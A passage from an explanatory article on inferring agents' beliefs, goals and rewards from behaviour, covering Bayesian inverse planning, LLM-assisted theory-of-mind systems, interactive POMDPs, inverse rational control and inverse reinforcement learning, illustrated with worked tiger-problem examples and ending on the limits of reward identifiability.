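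In the first experiment, 18 people watched agents try to reach one of three gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would fail. The new model produced the same inference. A softmax model instead shifted towards the yellow gem, because it assumes that the agent has worked out the consequences of every action, and such an agent would be very unlikely to waste the key if it wanted the red gem.

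In the second experiment, 27 people watched agents stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When an agent spelled "paer", people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear" and had made a mistake. The softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The new model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. Alanqary and colleagues chose its parameters to fit these judgements, but it also beat the softmax model under most other settings. The softmax model did slightly better when agents in the maze took a few false steps. It also did well on short-sighted plans with the blocks, which took only one or two moves to undo and so looked much like random slips. An observer needs the more complicated model mainly when an agent commits to a bad plan or confuses its goal.

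### Using language models to build the hypotheses

In all these experiments, researchers specified in advance which beliefs and goals the agent might have. People have to come up with the possibilities themselves, often in situations they have never seen before. Recent systems use language models to generate these possibilities.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a story and answers a question about somebody's mental state. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, extracts what happened, proposes a few possible beliefs or goals, and estimates probabilities such as how likely someone with a given belief is to act as described. The system combines these estimates using Bayes's rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another mental variable or an earlier event and tries again, with a small penalty for each added variable.

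In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor then uses the milk in the jug to make a cappuccino. In the system's first model, Noor is equally likely to believe that the jug holds oat milk or almond milk. After expanding the model, the system gives a probability of 0.9 to her believing it is oat milk, which is the right answer.

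AutoToM answered 82% of questions correctly across five tests of reasoning about mental states, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone and 74% for the best reasoning model in the comparison. It was also used to infer a partner's goal so that a simulated assistant could help with household chores. The pair finished 28% faster than the partner alone, compared with 7% faster when GPT-4o guessed the goal directly. The system stops expanding its model once its confidence is high, but it can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes leaves out a variable that matters.

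*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LIRAS. It uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to read the instructions and pictures from an experiment and write a formal model of the environment and the agent, in effect an MDP or POMDP. A separate program then performs the inverse planning.

Both teams tested their systems on the food-truck scenes. The table gives correlations with the original participants' average ratings. The two teams prepared the scenes differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

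| System | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| o3-mini-high, in the AutoToM tests | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| LIRAS | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's o3, in the LIRAS tests | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| LIRAS without the inverse-planning program | 0.19 | 0.03 |

In the last row, Gemini wrote the same kind of formal model but then had to draw the conclusions itself. It did no better than when it answered without a formal model, so LIRAS's advantage came from the calculation and not just from a clear description of the problem.

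Language models did better when the agent could see everything. When inferring goals in the 2009 mazes, o3-mini-high scored 0.97 and AutoToM 0.93. In several of Ying and colleagues' games with keys and gems, o3 matched or slightly beat LIRAS. All the language models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the results do not show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do unaided. LIRAS also needs a grid-like world and explicit rules, whereas people can usually guess unstated rules, such as that nobody can walk through a building.

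Another reason for combining the methods is that language models may answer standard questions about mental states using shortcuts. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites evidence that small changes to such questions can sharply reduce models' accuracy.

More recent work also uses language models in place of the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out what a person is trying to build. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, and the robot gives more weight to the goals whose predictions match what the person does. This avoids calculating an optimal policy for every goal. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), an earlier system, BIP-ALM (2024), kept Bayesian inverse planning and added a language model's estimates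 of the likelihoods.

### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

The student in the food-truck scene does not know or care that anyone is watching, but when agents affect each other, each may need to consider what the other believes. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) extended POMDPs to such cases with interactive POMDPs, which include a model of the other agent in the hidden state. That model can be a simple rule, such as "opens a door one time in ten", or it can include the other agent's beliefs and rewards and the assumption that it plans rationally.

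The example is a tiger problem for two people, Ann and Ben, who face the same doors. Whenever either of them opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. Each hears growls as before and also has a 90% chance of hearing a creak when the other opens a door. If Ben only listens, Ann has a 5% chance of hearing a false creak from each side.

How much Ann learns about the tiger from a door's creak depends on what she thinks Ben believes. She is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left when she hears a creak from the right. If she thought Ben was equally likely to open the right door or to listen, she should now be 95% sure that he opened it. The tiger may then have moved, so her belief that it is on the left falls to about 52%, before she takes account of any new growl. If she thought there was only a 2% chance that Ben was confident enough to open the door, the same creak lowers her belief only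 to 84%.

To update her belief, Ann has to predict what Ben will do under each model of him and how their actions will change the world. She also has to consider what Ben may have observed and how this would have changed his beliefs, and then account for her own observation. Ben may be doing the same with a model of Ann, which includes her model of him, and so on without end.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress by giving each agent a level. A level-0 agent solves an ordinary POMDP and treats everyone else's actions as noise in the environment. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent can also model level-1 agents, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving about Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) explains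 that sampling can reduce the number of nested beliefs an agent has to consider, but not the growth in possible plans as the agent looks further ahead.

Limiting the nesting also means that an agent may fail to predict someone who reasons at a higher level. In the food-truck experiments, the observer is at level 1 and the student at level 0. Suppose the student knows that a rival is watching, and walks past the Korean truck to make the rival think there is something better round the corner. The student is then reasoning at level 2, so an observer would need to be at level 3 to recognise the trick.

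### Do people really solve POMDPs?

Planning in a POMDP can be intractable even for a single set of beliefs and rewards, and inverse planning requires a plan for every combination the observer considers. Since people judge what the student wants without apparent effort, they presumably use shortcuts instead of computing all these plans.

Baker and colleagues reply that inverse planning is what the neuroscientist David Marr called a "computational-level" theory, which describes the judgements people make, not the steps by which they reach them. Similarly, we can say that a shopkeeper multiplies two numbers without saying whether she uses long multiplication or a calculator. Even the researchers' own programs found only approximate plans.

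People could reach similar judgements in several easier ways. An observer might guess the student's desires without assuming anything about his beliefs, then infer his beliefs from those desires. She might consider only a limited number of explanations at a time, as Alanqary and colleagues' program does with a sample of several hundred. Or she might have learned through practice to make quick guesses that approximate the full calculation. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) suggests that such approximations may be a sensible use of limited time and memory.

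This reply makes the theory more plausible, but it also means the experiments show less. They count against shortcuts that ignore what the agent can see or how far it has to walk, and against one particular set of motion cues. A better set of cues might have done as well as inverse planning.

Ying and colleagues have stronger evidence against fixed cues. They showed people identical animations of an agent collecting keys but changed the written rules. In one animation, people thought one gem was the most likely goal when each key worked only once. When keys could be reused, they thought a second gem was about equally likely. A rule that infers goals from movements alone cannot explain this change, because the movements were the same. People must have considered how the rules affected what the agent had reason to do, though they need not have calculated an optimal plan.

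These experiments reveal little about how any one person reasons. The correlations use average ratings, which can hide very different ways of thinking. If 70% of observers are certain that the student expected the Mexican truck and 30% are certain that he didn't, their average is the same as the rating of a single observer with a belief of 0.7. Alanqary and colleagues also asked people to describe the agents' mistakes. With the blocks, people were good at inferring goals and noticed 70% of the mistakes, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. A model of individual reasoning would have to explain this gap and predict how long people take, which explanations they never consider, and how distraction changes their judgements.

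## Estimating an agent's rewards and internal model from its behaviour

People who watch the student look for lunch can tell which food he probably likes best. Scientists and engineers often want numbers, such as how much effort an animal will spend on a piece of food, or how quickly a user forgets what she has seen. They can get them by fitting a POMDP to recorded behaviour. The methods differ mainly in how much the observer has to know about the agent beforehand.

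### When only the rewards are unknown

In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward function an agent is maximising from records of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Most early work assumed that the agent could see the state. Choi and Kim (2011) extended the problem to POMDPs in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. One of their motivating examples is a spoken dialogue system. Its designers can count how often it mishears people, but they cannot determine from this how bad a failed conversation is compared with asking one more question. In practice, experts adjusted the rewards by hand until the system behaved well.

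The observer may start with either of two kinds of evidence. One is the agent's complete policy. Suppose the observer of a tiger agent knows how accurate its hearing is and every reward except the penalty L for meeting the tiger. The agent's policy is to open a door once it has heard three more growls from one side than from the other. If this policy is optimal, waiting for a lead of three must be at least as good as stopping at two. The longer wait takes 1.55 more listens on average and makes meeting the tiger 2.47 percentage points less likely. Each avoided mistake saves L and also gains the reward of 10, so

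0.0247(L + 10) ≥ 1.55,

and L is at least about 53. Waiting for a lead of four must not be any better, and a similar calculation shows that L is at most about 316.

Andrew Ng and Russell's method for MDPs uses the same idea. In every state, the agent's action must be worth at least as much as each alternative. For a given policy, an action's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality. A standard algorithm can find rewards that satisfy them all.

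If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so zero rewards always satisfy the inequalities. Ng and Russell avoid this by choosing the rewards that make the agent's actions better than the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a penalty for having many non-zero rewards. This choice is an assumption about what agents want. According to Rawat and Rust, later work showed that it amounts to choosing the most probable reward function under a prior that expects most rewards to be close to zero.

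The other kind of evidence is a set of trajectories, which record what the agent did and observed on particular occasions. The observer usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the tiger problem, these could be finding the treasure, meeting the tiger and listening. An agent that waits for a lead of three finds the treasure 99.45% of the time, meets the tiger 0.55% of the time and listens 4.24 times on average. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by its feature's weight. The observer doesn't know the weights but can estimate the averages from the trajectories.

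Pieter Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which Choi and Kim adapted, begins with arbitrary weights and computes the best policy for them. It then finds weights under which the observed agent does better than every policy computed so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights gives the observed agent more than a small advantage. Some mixture of the computed policies then has nearly the same averages as the agent, so it earns nearly the same reward whatever the true weights are. A robot could therefore imitate the agent well without learning the agent's true rewards.

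Partial observability makes the problem harder with either kind of evidence. An MDP with finitely many states gives finitely many inequalities, but a POMDP has infinitely many beliefs at which the agent might have acted differently. A finite-state controller can describe a POMDP policy compactly, as a diagram in which each node gives an action and each observation leads to another node. The tiger agent's policy needs only seven nodes, one for each possible lead. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains that Choi and Kim check the agent's choices at a finite set of beliefs taken from its trajectories. The repeated search for a best policy also takes much more computation, because each new set of weights gives another POMDP to solve, so Choi and Kim use approximations.

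These calculations assume that the agent's internal model is correct, so an observer could still mistake overconfidence for indifference to the tiger.

### When the internal model is also unknown

Wu and colleagues developed inverse rational control to estimate θ, the parameters of an agent's reward function and internal model. The experimenter knows the structure of the task and can see the agent's observations and actions. The method has four steps:

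1. Choose starting values for θ.
2. Solve the POMDP that an agent with these parameters would think it faced. With softmax choice, this gives the probability of each action at each belief.
3. Use the recorded observations and actions to estimate what such an agent would have believed at each time.
4. Adjust θ to make the recorded actions and estimated beliefs more probable, then return to step 2. Stop when further adjustments make almost no difference.

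This is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the agent's belief. Each round improves the fit, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum rather than the best values overall. Softmax choice makes gradual improvement possible. If the agent always took the best action, a small change in θ would usually leave its choices unchanged, so the experimenter could not tell which way to adjust θ.

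Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has one action left, has heard one growl from the left, and opens the right door. With β = 0.5, an agent that knows its hearing is 85% accurate would do this 6% of the time, while one that thinks its hearing is 95% accurate would do it 94% of the time. The choice is therefore about 16 times as likely if the agent is overconfident. But an agent with correct beliefs and a penalty of only 27 for opening the tiger's door would also make this choice 94% of the time, so the experimenter needs to see other choices to tell the two explanations apart.

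Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated animal that moves between two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the animal is wrong about how quickly this happens. The colour on each box is an unreliable sign of whether it contains food. The animal gains a reward of 1 for finding food and 0.2 for resting between the boxes. It loses 0.3 for pressing a button to open a box and 0.2 for each move.

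| Probability per time step | True value | Value the animal assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

These errors affect when the animal thinks a box is worth opening. Suppose it has just emptied box 1 and ignores the colours. After five steps, it estimates the probability that the box contains food at 0.55, when the true probability is 0.50. After ten steps, its estimate is 0.65, slightly below the true probability of 0.67.

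Given 5,000 time steps of observations and actions, the method recovered parameters close to the animal's own, and its estimates of the animal's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the animal's actual beliefs. Wu and colleagues then simulated a second animal with the estimated parameters. It took each action about as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time in each place and left similar intervals between button presses.

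This was a favourable test, because the simulated animal had exactly the kind of internal model and softmax choice that the method assumes, and a real animal might not. With a real animal, the experimenter would also have no true parameters to check her estimates against and could not see exactly what the animal saw. Wu and colleagues assume that the animal's uncertainty comes mainly from the colours themselves, not from noise in its perception of them. They suggest that the method could also detect superstitions, such as a belief that food in one box makes food in the other more likely, though the experimenter would first have to include that belief among the possibilities.

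Solving a new POMDP each time θ changes takes a lot of computation. In 2020 Kwon and colleagues extended inverse rational control to tasks with continuous states and actions. As Krishnamurthy describes it, their method first learns a function that gives the optimal policy for any parameters in a continuous range, then finds the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

### When the agent's memory is limited

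Inverse rational control assumes that the agent never forgets what it has seen, though it may misunderstand the world. But a woman looking for her phone may search an unlikely place because she has forgotten where she last used it. To model such forgetting, Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a stored record of past observations and actions that can change over time.

An agent with such a record cannot use the ordinary belief update, because that update starts from the previous belief, which includes evidence the agent may have forgotten. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard two growls from the left and believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is there. If it forgets one growl, its belief should fall to 0.85, although it has observed nothing new. Zhu and colleagues' agents therefore recalculate their beliefs from scratch at every step by applying Bayes's rule to their current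 records. Each agent treats its record as accurate, so it can apply the rule correctly to events that never happened.

They tested the model in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. A simulated user starts in a corridor with a room at the bottom that contains an object, such as a ball. The corridor branches at the top, and the user has to take the branch that leads to the same object. The user gets a larger reward for choosing correctly sooner, and no reward for choosing wrongly. It can see only the squares immediately around it.

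In this experiment θ is a single number, the memory-decay rate. At every step, the user forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each of 11 decay rates, so each user had learned to act as well as it could with its own memory.

| Decay rate θ | Chance that one sighting survives five steps | Typical behaviour |
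|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Takes one step to see the object, then goes directly to the correct branch |
| 0.4 | 8% | Looks at the object for longer before leaving |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | Forgets the object on the way and goes back to check |
| 1 | 0% | Does not look, and chooses a branch at random |

Returning to the room is a sensible response to having forgotten the object, though it may look like a random slip. It is also sensible for the user with no memory not to look, since looking would take time without improving its choice.

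To estimate θ from these movements, an observer also has to consider what the user may have forgotten at each point. The number of possible memories grows too quickly to check them all, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which keeps a weighted sample. The outer layer contains candidate values of θ. For each candidate, the inner layer contains a sample of memories the user might now have.

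After each action, the program adds the latest observation to every sampled record and lets the record decay at its candidate rate. It then calculates what a user with that record would believe and how likely that user would be to take the action. Records gain weight if they make the action likely, and a candidate value of θ gains weight if its records do so on average. For example, when a user goes back to the room, records in which the object is missing gain weight. A decay rate of 0 becomes very unlikely, because a user with a perfect memory would have little reason to go back.

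Zhu and colleagues tested all 11 decay rates with five random seeds each. After 100 steps, the estimated decay rate was wrong by an average of 0.0087, with a standard error of 0.0035. Guessing 0.5 for every user would have given an average error of 0.27. Most of the improvement came within 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. When the true rate was 0.4, the estimate was split between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because users with these rates often behave alike. When users' choices were very noisy, the estimates improved more slowly and were less accurate.

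The final error is small partly because the true rate was always one of the 11 candidates. The program was also given the rule by which memories decay and only had to find the rate.

The researchers then used these estimates to control a simulated assistant. The assistant is given the goal's location but cannot observe what the user remembers. At each step it can do nothing, remind the user of an earlier observation for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. Its decision problem is a POMDP in which the user's memory and decay rate are hidden. The user always believes a reminder, but follows a recommendation only when unsure what to do.

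After training, the assistant rarely interrupted users with decay rates up to 0.3. It gave many more reminders and recommendations to users with rates between 0.4 and 0.8, often just before they had to choose a branch. For rates of 0.9 or more it relied more on recommendations, because these users would probably forget a reminder immediately. The assistant learned only which kind of help to give and when, while fixed rules determined which observation or move to mention.

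All the users in these experiments were simulated, and both they and the program knew the true transition and observation probabilities. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. The experiments therefore show that an observer who already knows the form of a memory limit can recover it from behaviour, but they do not show that people forget in this way.

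Agents may also be limited in how much they can plan. *Modeling boundedly rational agents with latent inference budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) explains errors by limits on how much inference an agent can perform. Behaviour can reveal such a limit. For example, in the version of the tiger problem where the agent can also wait in silence, an observer who knows the rewards can tell from the first action whether the agent plans at least three steps ahead.

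### Testing without a full model

The methods above require the observer to know or model what the agent can observe, but economists have developed a test that does not. It checks whether an agent's behaviour is consistent with rational inattention, in which the agent weighs better decisions against the attention they require. The test is based on a theorem of Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, and Krishnamurthy presents it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

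The analyst watches the agent in at least two situations with different rewards. She sees the true state and the agent's action, for example where the tiger was and which door the agent opened. She does not need to know what the agent heard or how well it hears. She does have to assume that its prior beliefs and its cost of attention are the same in every situation, and that she has seen enough trials to know how often it takes each action in each state. The agent's behaviour is then consistent with rational inattention if and only if some rewards and attention costs satisfy two sets of inequalities:

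- No improving action switches: whenever the agent takes an action, no other action would have a higher expected reward, given how often each state occurs when the agent takes that action.
- No improving attention cycles: the agent could not increase its total expected reward by exchanging how it pays attention in one situation for how it pays attention in another.

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem must open a door after listening. The penalty for meeting the tiger is 100 in one situation and 5 in the other, and the reward for finding the treasure is 10 in both. The first set of inequalities requires the agent to choose the safe door at least half the time. The second requires it to be at least as accurate when the penalty is 100 as when it is 5.

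An agent fails the test if it is 73% accurate when the tiger carries a penalty of 100 and 95% accurate when the penalty is 5. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1.10 in the first situation and 0.15 in the second. Swapping the two levels of attention would gain 24.2 in the first and lose 3.3 in the second, without changing the total cost of attention. So no cost of attention could make this agent's choices optimal.

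When an agent's behaviour satisfies the inequalities, they give a range of possible costs or rewards. With λ = 15, the rationally inattentive agent described earlier is 99.9% accurate when the tiger carries a penalty of 100 and 73% accurate when the penalty is 5. The extra accuracy is worth 29.5 in the first situation and would be worth 4.0 in the second. The agent chose it only in the first, so the cost of the extra attention must be between 4.0 and 29.5. The true cost is about 8.7, but these two situations don't provide enough information to find it.

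The analyst in this example already knew the rewards. If she knew the cost of attention instead, she could use the inequalities to find possible rewards. If she knew neither, the test would be much weaker, because constant rewards and a zero cost of attention satisfy every inequality. Krishnamurthy suggests requiring the inequalities to hold by a positive margin, which rules out this trivial solution.

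The test also works when the agent gathers evidence over many steps, because the analyst can treat everything the agent hears before opening a door as one long observation. Suppose the analyst observes two versions of the ordinary tiger problem with different penalties. In the first, the agent listens 2.68 times on average and opens the right door 96.98% of the time. In the second, it listens 4.24 times on average and opens the right door 99.45% of the time. If each listen costs 1 and the treasure is worth 10, the penalty must be at most about 53 in the first version and at least about 53 in the second.

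An observer with a full model would find the same boundary, but could also calculate that the second penalty is at most 316 by working out how well the agent would have done if it had waited for a lead of four. The analyst cannot make that comparison because she does not know how well the agent hears, so she can compare only strategies that the agent has used.

Real analysts see a limited number of trials, so an optimal agent may fail the test by chance. Krishnamurthy describes statistical bounds on how often this happens. He also reports that the commenting behaviour of groups of YouTube users is consistent with rational inattention, and that models based on this theory predicted their behaviour very accurately. Deep neural networks that classify images often satisfy the inequalities too. A network can pass without deliberating about how much attention to give, so passing the test is weak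 evidence about how an agent makes its decisions.

### Dynamic discrete choice in economics

Economists began estimating rewards from sequences of choices in the 1980s, over a decade before the first work on inverse reinforcement learning. They call this dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields now use nearly the same mathematics. But economists usually want to predict how people would respond to a new policy, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mostly want machines to behave like skilled people.

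A study of Denmark's tax on new cars illustrates the first aim. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has changed little, so researchers cannot learn the effect of a lower tax directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Research for Google Maps illustrates the second aim. Researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters that improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

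In the 1980s Rust introduced a method that searches for the rewards that best fit people's choices, and solves the whole decision problem again for each set of rewards it tries. Inverse rational control has a similar structure. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of this computation. Under softmax choice, the frequencies of two actions reveal the difference between their values. In the notation used here,

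Q(b,a) − Q(b,a') = (1/β) log[π(a|b)/π(a'|b)].

For example, if an agent in the tiger problem with β = 0.5 listens 94% of the time and opens the right door 6% of the time, then the value of listening must be log(0.94/0.06)/0.5 ≈ 5.5 higher than that of opening the right door. The economist can calculate this difference from the data without solving the agent's decision problem. Inferring rewards from values requires further assumptions, such as knowing the reward for one action in every state.

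Economists also commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that the transition probabilities people assume are the true ones. Some newer methods work directly from recorded transitions without estimating these probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still rely implicitly on rational expectations. Rational expectations would be a poor assumption for Wu and colleagues' foraging animal, whose mistakes come from assuming the wrong probabilities.

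When the rewards are known, an economist can drop this assumption and estimate beliefs instead. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025) does this for professional tennis players, assuming that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. It uses the directions in which players serve to infer how they think each direction affects their chances, and attributes their suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Unlike the simulated animals and maze users, the players are real people making decisions they care about. The conclusion still depends on the assumed reward and on restrictions on the form of their beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on whether their mistakes come from false beliefs or from an inability to optimise.

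Field experiments can test such models when the true parameters are unknown. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a model using only the control group of an experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is a harder test than recovering the parameters of a simulated agent, because real people may not behave as the model assumes. However, a model with the wrong beliefs and rewards could still pass, because the test only checks predictions of behaviour.

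## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about beliefs and rewards

The tiger agent with one action left may open the right door after hearing one growl from the left for several reasons. It may overestimate its hearing, believing it to be 95% accurate, or it may be a softmax agent with β = 0.5 that chose the worse action by chance. It may also mind the tiger less than the observer assumed. With a penalty of 50, opening the door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1, against −1 for listening.

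Different combinations of beliefs and wants can also explain the same choice. Let q be the accuracy the agent attributes to its hearing and L the penalty for meeting the tiger. An agent that makes no slips opens the door whenever L is below (10q + 1)/(1 − q), which is about 63 when q is 0.85, 100 when q is 0.9 and 210 when q is 0.95. Seeing the agent open the door once rules out only the combinations of q and L above this limit.

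Further observations can separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | Same choice again | Same choice after learning that its hearing is 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates its hearing | Opens the door | Listens |
| Has a penalty of 50 | Opens the door | Opens the door |
| Slipped | Listens 94% of the time | Listens 94% of the time |

This works because the observer considers only three possibilities. An agent that still opens the door may have a low penalty, or it may not believe what the experimenter told it. An agent that now listens may have corrected its belief, or the conversation may have made it more afraid of tigers. The experimenter can test these possibilities too, but interpreting any test requires an assumption about how the agent turns beliefs and rewards into actions.

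### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without such an assumption. A "planner" F turns a person's reward function r into a policy π, so F(r) = π. The planner includes all the person's biases and limits. The observer knows π completely, so she can predict what the person would do in every situation and would learn nothing more by watching. She must work out F and r from π. The setting is an MDP, but it also covers POMDPs with discrete states, because the modeller can include the agent's whole history in the state.

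Any reward function is compatible with an agent's policy π, since the planner might produce π whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three ways of splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function that fit the policy perfectly but are useless as explanations.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the tiger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
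| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | It dislikes everything it does |

A fourth split reverses both the intended planner and rewards. In the tiger problem, the agent would value meeting the tiger at +100, finding the treasure at −10 and listening at +1, and would always choose the action with the lowest expected total. It would make the same choices as an agent that fears the tiger and plans well. Telling the agents how accurate their hearing is, or changing how many actions they have left, would not distinguish them.

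Rawat and Rust say that economics and machine learning share the problem that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The ambiguity is usually milder than in the tiger example. Some of it, such as the scale of the rewards, is harmless, and an observer can resolve much of the rest by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. In the tiger example, the observer already knows what the agent would do everywhere but still cannot tell whether it loves or hates the tiger.

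Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a helper acting on the agent's behalf. The theorem shows that, whatever policy the helper follows, it does at least half as badly as the worst possible case under some reward function. Without assumptions about the agent's planner, the helper cannot rule out that reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not help to split an agent's behaviour into its rewards and its way of choosing actions. They measure the simplicity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

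A program can produce the policy from any split by running the planner on the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no split can be much simpler than the policy. The three useless splits are also easy to construct from the policy, so they are about as simple as a split can be. For example, the second needs only one line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and another that picks the action with the highest reward. The reversed split adds only two minus signs to the intended one.

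The rest of the argument is that the intended split is probably more complicated than the useless ones, because it has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants, and the policy does not contain this information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records what people would pay but not how much of that price was a mistake. People disagree about such questions across and within cultures, and one person's answer may change with the wording of the question.

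Armstrong and Mindermann present this last part as a conjecture. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the intended split is a single symbol. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed split is still a problem, because it is almost exactly as simple as the intended one. Penalising slow programs does not exclude the useless splits either.

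### Adding assumptions, or looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer people's rewards from their behaviour, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must already share some such assumptions.

Some assumptions are uncontroversial. If we assume that people usually get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, we can reject the split in which the agent wants to meet the tiger but always fails. We still can't reject the split in which the agent wants to do exactly what it does, since that agent always succeeds. To reject that one, we might assume that people mostly want outcomes, such as finding treasure, rather than particular movements at particular moments. We cannot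 infer how strongly someone is biased from either assumption.

Resource rationality might supply more detailed assumptions. If human biases were good uses of limited thinking in the environments where people evolved, a theory of those environments would predict the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

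We could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

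If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But the reader would have to interpret the code's variables correctly, and the variables in brains and neural networks are not labelled. Watching Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would also help in practice, though that again relies on assumptions about how she plans.

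The choice of assumptions can have serious consequences. Suppose a company shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. Software that models her as rational will infer that she wanted it. If the software allows for manipulation, it may instead infer that her wants are unchanged and the advertisement made her act against them. Her purchase is consistent with both inferences, but only the second gives a system designed to serve her wants a reason to stop showing the advertisement.

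### When the assumed decision rule is slightly wrong

Most methods for inferring rewards assume a decision rule, such as exact reward maximisation or softmax choice. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) studied what happens when this assumption is wrong, which researchers call misspecification. The effect of misspecification depends on what the observer gets wrong, as the tiger problem shows.

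Some errors do little harm. If the agent's β is 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.25, she will infer rewards twice as large as the real ones, but the inferred rewards represent the same preferences. The error matters more if she fixes the rewards for treasure and listening at their true values and estimates only the penalty. She will then infer a penalty of 137 instead of 100 from how often the agent opens the right door after one growl. If she assumes β = 1, she will infer 82.

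Errors about the discount factor can be worse. An agent with γ = 0.8 opens a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. An observer who assumes no discounting will mistake the agent's impatience for less concern about the tiger, and infer that the penalty is between about 4 and 53 when it is really 100.

A small error about the agent's beliefs can be worse still. Suppose the agent always chooses the action it believes is best, but thinks its hearing is 91% accurate when it is 85%. After one growl, with one action left, it expects 0.1 from opening the safer door and −1 from listening, so it always opens the door. The observer assumes that the agent knows its true accuracy and follows softmax choice with β = 0.5. The penalty that best fits these choices is then about 7, and more observations of the same choice would make her more certain of this figure. If she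 had assumed exact maximisation, she would have concluded only that the penalty was below 63, which is also wrong but by much less.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a misspecified model of someone's rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. The best protection is to test the model in a new situation. With a penalty of 7, a softmax agent that has heard nothing should listen only about 11% of the time and otherwise open a door at random, but the real agent always listens first. A single trial would therefore cast doubt on the observer's conclusion, although she couldn't tell from it which of her assumptions was wrong.

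### Recovering what an agent knows when its goals are known

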